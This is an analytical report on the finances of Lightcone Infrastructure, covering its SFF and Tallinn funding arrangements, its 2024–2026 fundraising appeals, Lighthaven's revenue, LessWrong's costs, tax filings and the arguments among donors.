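The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recruits a new group of recommenders for each round and has no permanent committee that could decide to rescue a grantee. The recommenders estimate how much good additional money would do at each applicant. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that grant sizes result from combining these estimates with the funder's own.

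Habryka says that, historically, about half the recommenders have had to recuse themselves from judging Lightcone, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is strict about conflicts of interest and many of them are friends of his team. Lightcone also helped build the software that SFF uses to allocate its grants. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's twelve recommenders, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who sits on CFAR's board and has called Lightcone his first choice for a donation. Strict recusal is a reasonable way to handle such ties, but it excludes many of the people most likely to favour Lightcone. It does not explain the fall in funding since 2022, because recusals were already a problem before then.

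The settlement advance was new. Of the $1.7 million that went to the FTX estate, Tallinn expected to recover $1.29 million by paying only half of what SFF later recommended for Lightcone. After the negotiations, he had decided this was fairer than recovering the full amount. The remaining $410,000 was in effect a gift.

Because only half of each recommendation counts towards the $1.29 million, SFF has to recommend twice that amount before the withholding ends:

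| | Recommended | Paid to Lightcone | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grant of $1 million, as an example | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Everything until the advance is recovered | $2,580,000 | $1,290,000 | $1,290,000 |
| The December 2025 matching offer, if fully used | $650,000 | $325,000 | $325,000 |

The last row comes from SFF's offer to match public donations. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match, which the withholding cut to 12.5%. SFF would match up to $2.6 million in donations, so the match could add at most $325,000.

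Habryka added that meeting the fundraising target would bring Lightcone "very close" to receiving its SFF money in full again. If so, Tallinn had already withheld almost $965,000 by December 2025, and Lightcone had received the same amount in cash, about what SFF gave in 2022. SFF could not replace two larger funders while also recovering the advance, though it had not become less generous.

### How much of the 2022 funding was left

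In the November 2024 appeal, Habryka estimated "extremely roughly" that Lightcone had kept one sixth of its 2022 funding. Two of its three big funders had gone, and the third would pay only half of what it recommended, leaving half of one third. This calculation treats the three funders as equal, but by his own list of the year's income, their contributions were far from equal.

| How to count the 2022 funding | Total | Share from SFF and Tallinn | Left after halving |
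|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal funders, as Habryka assumed | – | 33% | 17% |
| Grants as received | $9.5 million | 11% | 5% |
| Grants, with Open Philanthropy's spread over two years | $7.25 million | 14% | 7% |
| Grants as received, plus Tallinn's $3.3 million construction loan | $12.8 million | 34% | 17% |

Lightcone kept between one nineteenth and one fifteenth of its grant funding, so Habryka's estimate understates the loss. The estimate matches the actual sums only if Tallinn's loan, which Lightcone has to repay, counts as funding. However, comparing against 2022 makes the loss look larger, because FTX was giving generously that year.

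### The EA Infrastructure Fund

The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that serve the effective altruism movement, also gave Lightcone a grant in mid-2025. That grant and more money from SFF allowed Lightcone to make its deferred interest payment without taking out another loan.

The grant was a departure for both sides. Habryka had written in 2024 that Lightcone had never applied to the Infrastructure Fund or its sister fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, because of a conflict of interest. He helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, and one of his colleagues there was also heavily involved in the Infrastructure Fund. If that colleague rejected Lightcone, for example, Habryka might retaliate by opposing grants the colleague favoured, and it would be hard to rule this out.

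Habryka did not expect a second grant. The Infrastructure Fund was becoming part of the Centre for Effective Altruism and getting new leaders, who he thought would be much more worried about being associated with Lightcone. Newer AI safety funding programmes, such as those of the British research agency ARIA and the AI companies, paid for research but not for the websites and buildings that researchers use.

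## The public fundraisers since November 2024 and the accounts they disclosed

Good Ventures no longer funded Lightcone Infrastructure, and SFF was paying only half of what it recommended. So on 30 November 2024 Lightcone asked the people who used its website and campus for about $3 million to get through the next twelve months. It had around $200,000 in the bank, enough for five or six weeks at the rate it expected to lose money.

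### The first appeal

When a reader asked about costs, Habryka posted a budget for the coming year. The last two rows here add the interest payment that Lightcone had postponed.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Core staff (six people) | $1.4 million |
| Lighthaven upkeep, including $300,000 of property tax | $1.6 million |
| Mortgage interest | $1 million |
| Software and accounting staff | $0.33 million |
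| Hosting and software subscriptions | $0.12 million |
| Total costs | $4.45 million |
| Expected income from Lighthaven | –$2.55 million |
| Shortfall | $1.9 million |
| Deferred interest payment | $1 million |
| Needed from donors | $2.9 million |

Habryka divided the target into three parts. The first million would pay the deferred interest and keep Lightcone going until May. The second would fund it until the next interest payment in November, and the third would cover that payment and the rest of 2025.

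He has given conflicting dates for the deferred payment. In the first appeal, he wrote that it had fallen due in early November 2024 and that Lightcone had negotiated a delay until March 2025. In a footnote to the second appeal, a year later, he wrote that Lightcone had deferred it from 2023 to 2024. The first version is almost certainly right, because he wrote it within weeks of the due date and the main text of the second appeal agrees with it. Lightcone made the payment in 2025.

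Lightcone had kept operating partly by underpaying its staff. According to Habryka, salaries had averaged half their normal level for the previous six to eight months. He had given up all of his own pay and, at the end of 2023, donated about $300,000 from cryptocurrency that had risen in value.

A donor known as Drethelin opened the appeal with $150,000, and Lightcone named a garden after him. Other donations ranged from $10 to $25,000. So many people wanted a bench with a plaque that Lightcone ran short and doubled the price to $2,000. The fundraiser had raised just over $2 million when it ended in January 2025, which left Lightcone short by roughly the amount of the deferred interest. Its fallback was a loan against the building next to Lighthaven, on terms Habryka considered poor, but grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 made the loan unnecessary.

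### The second appeal

Habryka published the next appeal on 13 December 2025, with less than a month's money left. He reported that Lightcone had used $3.1 million in donations that year, close to what he had forecast. The total hides two errors that partly cancelled out:

| | Budget | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven, after its income and one year's interest | $0.05 million | $0.4 million |
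| Everything else | $1.85 million | $1.7 million |
| Deferred interest payment | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total from donations | $2.9 million | $3.1 million |

With no deferred payment to make, Lightcone needed less for 2026. Habryka set out what would happen at different levels of giving:

- Below $1.4 million, he expected to shut Lightcone down and sell Lighthaven. He would find a home for LessWrong's content but did not expect to run the site on a much smaller budget.
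- At $1.4 million, Lightcone would survive by mortgaging the building next door.
- At $2 million, it could carry on as before, with one more major project and one or two new staff.
- The target was $3 million, which would also give it some reserves.

In the second case, the mortgage would cost around $70,000 a year in interest. If Lightcone borrowed $600,000, the difference between $1.4 million and $2 million, that implies a rate of nearly 12%, more than twice what Tallinn charges on the main loan.

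By 7 June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 towards a goal of $2 million. That is only $57,000 above the shutdown level, but the true total was probably higher, because Lightcone also took donations through partner organisations in Europe and invited people with large crypto gifts or unusual assets to contact it directly. If the page leaves out SFF's reduced match, that would add about $182,000, bringing the total to $1.64 million. Lightcone would still have needed another $360,000 from elsewhere to carry on as before.

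### Whether Lighthaven pays for itself

Lighthaven has earned more than Habryka forecast in both years for which he has published figures, and it has also cost more.

| | Revenue | Running costs | Interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, forecast | $1 million | $0.8 million | $1 million | –$0.8 million |
| 2024, estimated that November | $1.8 million | $1.6 million | $1 million | –$0.8 million |
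| 2025, forecast | $2.6 million | $1.6 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 2025, result | $3.2 million | $2.6 million | $1 million | –$0.4 million |

In 2025 the venue earned $600,000 more than it cost to run, which paid for 60% of the year's interest. Habryka described this as roughly breaking even. He pointed out that Lightcone had applied for a property tax exemption, and that a refund of about $300,000 would remove most of the loss. But the 2025 forecast already included that tax, so the tax doesn't explain why running costs were $1 million over forecast. Some of the increase may come from counting staff differently. An earlier budget on Manifund, a website where charities raise money, listed $300,000 for Lighthaven's own core staff, while the December 2024 budget put all core staff in one line.

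Several readers suggested charging more, which Habryka had already said he expected to do. Lightcone had been asking organisations it knew for the most they would pay, estimating its own extra cost of hosting them, and setting the price halfway between the two. On average the maximum was about twice the cost, so clients were paying about three-quarters of what they said the venue was worth to them. If that held for every client, charging the full amount would have brought in another $1 million in 2025, and 40% of that would have covered the loss. But the estimate relies on what clients said they would pay, and a client charged its maximum has no reason to come back.

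The forecast for 2026 was less certain. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, had booked Lighthaven for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, well over a third of the venue's revenue. It was moving its summer programme to a space of its own. Habryka still expected revenue to grow by $100,000 to $200,000, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client. The monthly averages offer some support for this. MATS brought in about $240,000 a month, while all other revenue averaged at least $270,000 a month over the remaining seven months, including days when the campus was empty. But if Lighthaven lost all of the MATS revenue, it would need at least $1.3 million in new bookings to meet his forecast, and he doubted that it could complete the switch to other clients within the year.

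Lightcone's events make little difference to these totals. LessOnline, its annual conference for bloggers, made $50,000 to $100,000 in 2025. Inkhaven, a month-long writing residency, cost about $50,000 net, mainly because it used a campus that Lightcone could have rented to someone else.

### What LessWrong costs

Lightcone doesn't publish a separate budget for LessWrong, but a fair guess from its figures is about $1.2 million a year. Habryka expected about 65% of core staff time in 2025 to go to the site, which comes to $910,000. Hosting and subscriptions bring that to $1.03 million. The software and accounting staff cost another $330,000, which would bring the total to $1.36 million if all their work were for LessWrong. The budget on Manifund includes $1.4 million for LessWrong and related online work, nearly all of it for staff.

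Habryka calculated that advertising on the site's 20 million annual page views would earn about $40,000, roughly 3% of the cost.

By this estimate, if donors had covered all of LessWrong's costs in 2026 and nothing else, Lightcone would still have been below the $1.4 million threshold at which Habryka planned to close it.

### The arguments over giving

Many donors gave out of gratitude or a sense of fairness, without claiming that Lightcone was the best charity. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000. He chose the amount so that the forum would be reasonably well funded if every user followed the same rule. He thought that money beyond the $3 million needed to avoid large cuts would probably do more good elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures research group, gave $10,000 with his wife. He called Lightcone one of the best places to donate, though he expected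 LessWrong to matter less as AI became a common subject elsewhere.

Habryka also claimed that Lightcone was probably the best option a donor had. His main new evidence in 2025 was *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress by Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures. Lightcone built its website. Readers had spent about 745,000 hours on the site that year, compared with 579,000 hours on material from the careers charity 80,000 Hours in its latest impact report. Habryka credited Lightcone with 30% of the scenario's impact. If that impact is valued at the roughly $15 million the charity spends each year, Lightcone's share would be worth $4.5 million, more than twice what it needed for 2026. But AI Futures put Lightcone's share closer to 15%, which gives $2.25 million, barely more than Lightcone's needs. The method also measures only attention, and Habryka acknowledged that he was assuming the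 attention did good.

#### Paying for the venue

One donor who gave $500 in 2024 said he would have given more if so much of the money were not going to Lighthaven, which he feared might fail and take LessWrong with it. Habryka disagreed. He said Lighthaven was close to covering its costs, while LessWrong earned almost nothing and might one day depend on the venue's income. The donor doubled his gift after a colleague of Habryka's added that just under half of that year's donations would go to Lighthaven, mostly because of the deferred interest.

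The colleague's estimate was more accurate than Habryka's. Lightcone used $3.1 million in donations in 2025, of which $1.4 million (45%) went to Lighthaven. Without the deferred payment, the share would have been 19%. Lighthaven has not yet subsidised LessWrong. The donor was right that the two depend on each other, because Lightcone would sell the venue and stop running the site if donations fell too low.

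CinnasVerses, an anonymous critic on the discussion site Lemmy, objected more harshly, suggesting that donors to Lightcone were really paying Tallinn's company, which would keep the property if Lightcone defaulted. Donors do help to pay the interest, and Lightcone paid two years' worth in 2025. The critic also supposed that repaying Tallinn was Lightcone's largest expense, but core staff cost more in a normal year, and the payments cover only interest. The loan is also cheap compared with what commercial lenders offered.

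Other readers had the opposite preference. One would gladly have recommended Lighthaven to donors but thought LessWrong encouraged groupthink and drew discussion away from independent blogs. He wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organisations so that people could choose.

#### Salaries and new features

The $1.4 million budget for six people comes to about $233,000 each. A pseudonymous commenter thought this was too much for an organisation close to bankruptcy and proposed halving it. Habryka replied that Lightcone had already done so. Another commenter noted that the figure included payroll taxes and health insurance, so take-home pay was lower.

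Both replies are fair, but the budget assumed that salaries would return to normal. Keeping them at half would have saved up to $700,000 a year, over a third of the regular shortfall. Habryka thought he would lose staff if he tried this. His policy was to pay people about 70% of what they could earn in industry, so half pay meant about 35%. He said he would rather encourage them to take better-paid jobs than ask them to live on that indefinitely.

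Another reader considered LessWrong a clear success but suspected that further features were making it worse. Habryka replied that without active development the site would probably die within three or four years. He said its first version had kept its moderators and servers but still declined, in part because it adapted poorly to mobile phones. The reader became more optimistic. On Manifund, however, Habryka also blamed that decline on a lack of dedicated moderation staff, which makes the precedent less clear than his reply suggested.

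Some of the later technical work, such as new moderation tools, was hard to avoid. The volume of new posts more than tripled in 2025, and much of it was AI-written text that broke the site's rules. The tools cut the time needed to process new posts by around 40%. A rewrite of the site's underlying code is easier to question, because it took about eight months of staff time, worth around $155,000 at the budgeted rate, and Habryka's staff disagreed about whether it was a good idea.

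#### Mikhail Samin's case against donating

Mikhail Samin has publicly recommended against giving to Lightcone, and Habryka included a summary of Samin's reasons in the second appeal. Samin argues that Lightcone can use its resources in ways the community wouldn't endorse, and says he knows people who regret their donations. He also accuses Habryka of putting personal conflicts above shared goals, and argues that LessWrong costs much less to run than Lightcone spends.

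LessWrong accounts for perhaps $1.2 million of Lightcone's $4.45 million budget, and hosting and subscriptions account for only $120,000. How much that counts against Lightcone depends on whether the forum needs its developers and on what a donor thinks of the other projects. In October 2025, for example, Lightcone built the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. Habryka called this a weird project for Lightcone. The clients paid the market rate, so donors didn't obviously subsidise it. Donors did subsidise the work on *AI 2027*, because Lightcone received about $100,000 for it and spent more than that on salaries. Lightcone also acts as fiscal sponsor for other projects without charging them, giving up an estimated $60,000 to $120,000 in fees in 2025.

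Accounts can't show whether the charge about Habryka's character is true. Kokotajlo wrote in 2024 that Lightcone's standards of honesty and integrity were perhaps the highest in its field. He knew the organisation well, but his group was already working with it, and he joined its board a month later.

### What the tax filings confirm

Lightcone was leaving CFAR during 2024, so its finances for that year are spread over more than one tax return. The 2024 return of Lightcone's own charity, republished by the tax-data website Siviq, confirms several of Habryka's statements. The charity began the year with $50, as he had told forum readers. He went without a salary until December, when CFAR billed the charity for $3,000 of his wages. Contributions were $1.57 million, which is consistent with an appeal that raised just over $2 million and ran into January.

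The charity ended 2024 with $648,048 in cash, about $350,000 less than the interest due in March. This is consistent with Habryka's account that the organisation could not yet pay its mortgage, although CFAR still employed most of the staff and may have held other money for Lightcone. The charity also gave $158,765, nearly a fifth of its spending, to the company that owned the hotel. This return doesn't include the hotel's own revenue, so it can't be used to check Habryka's figures for Lighthaven.

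In the first appeal, Habryka didn't mention that he was the charity's only voting board member, as he remained until January 2025, or that the charity had no independent audit. So people who gave in December 2024 were relying almost entirely on him.

CFAR's returns for the earlier years are in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings. CFAR reported $11.1 million in contributions for 2022, enough to include the $9.5 million in grants on Habryka's list. Its liabilities rose by $20.2 million that year, which matches Tallinn's loan. In 2023 it took in $457,000 in rent, so Lighthaven's income roughly quadrupled the following year if Habryka's figure for 2024 is right.

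The 2023 return also shows pay before the cuts. Eight team leads earned an average of $212,000, ranging from $151,000 to $340,000, and Habryka earned the least. The commenter who objected to salaries of $230,000 was roughly right about the amount.

The $8.5 million in contributions that CFAR recorded for 2023 includes money for CFAR's own work and may include the whole of Open Philanthropy's two-year grant. This could explain why the total looks high for a year in which Lightcone was struggling to survive.

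### Money from Anthropic's staff

In the second appeal, Habryka gave Anthropic about a 35% chance of going public in 2026. Many Anthropic employees had promised to give away part of their wealth, and he thought they might be trying to donate more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026, with only about half of it reaching charities. He wanted Lightcone to help them decide where to give, but admitted that its rather adversarial attitude to AI companies made it an awkward choice. One reader said it would be sad to let Lightcone die "just before the cavalry arrives", and asked whether a few rich Anthropic employees might soon cover most of its needs.

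The donation page doesn't list donors' employers, so its total of $1.46 million in June 2026 doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff contributed. Lightcone's tax return for 2026 isn't due until 2027, and the public version will leave out donors' names. Unless Lightcone or the donors announce such gifts, outsiders may see only a rise in the total contributions it reports.
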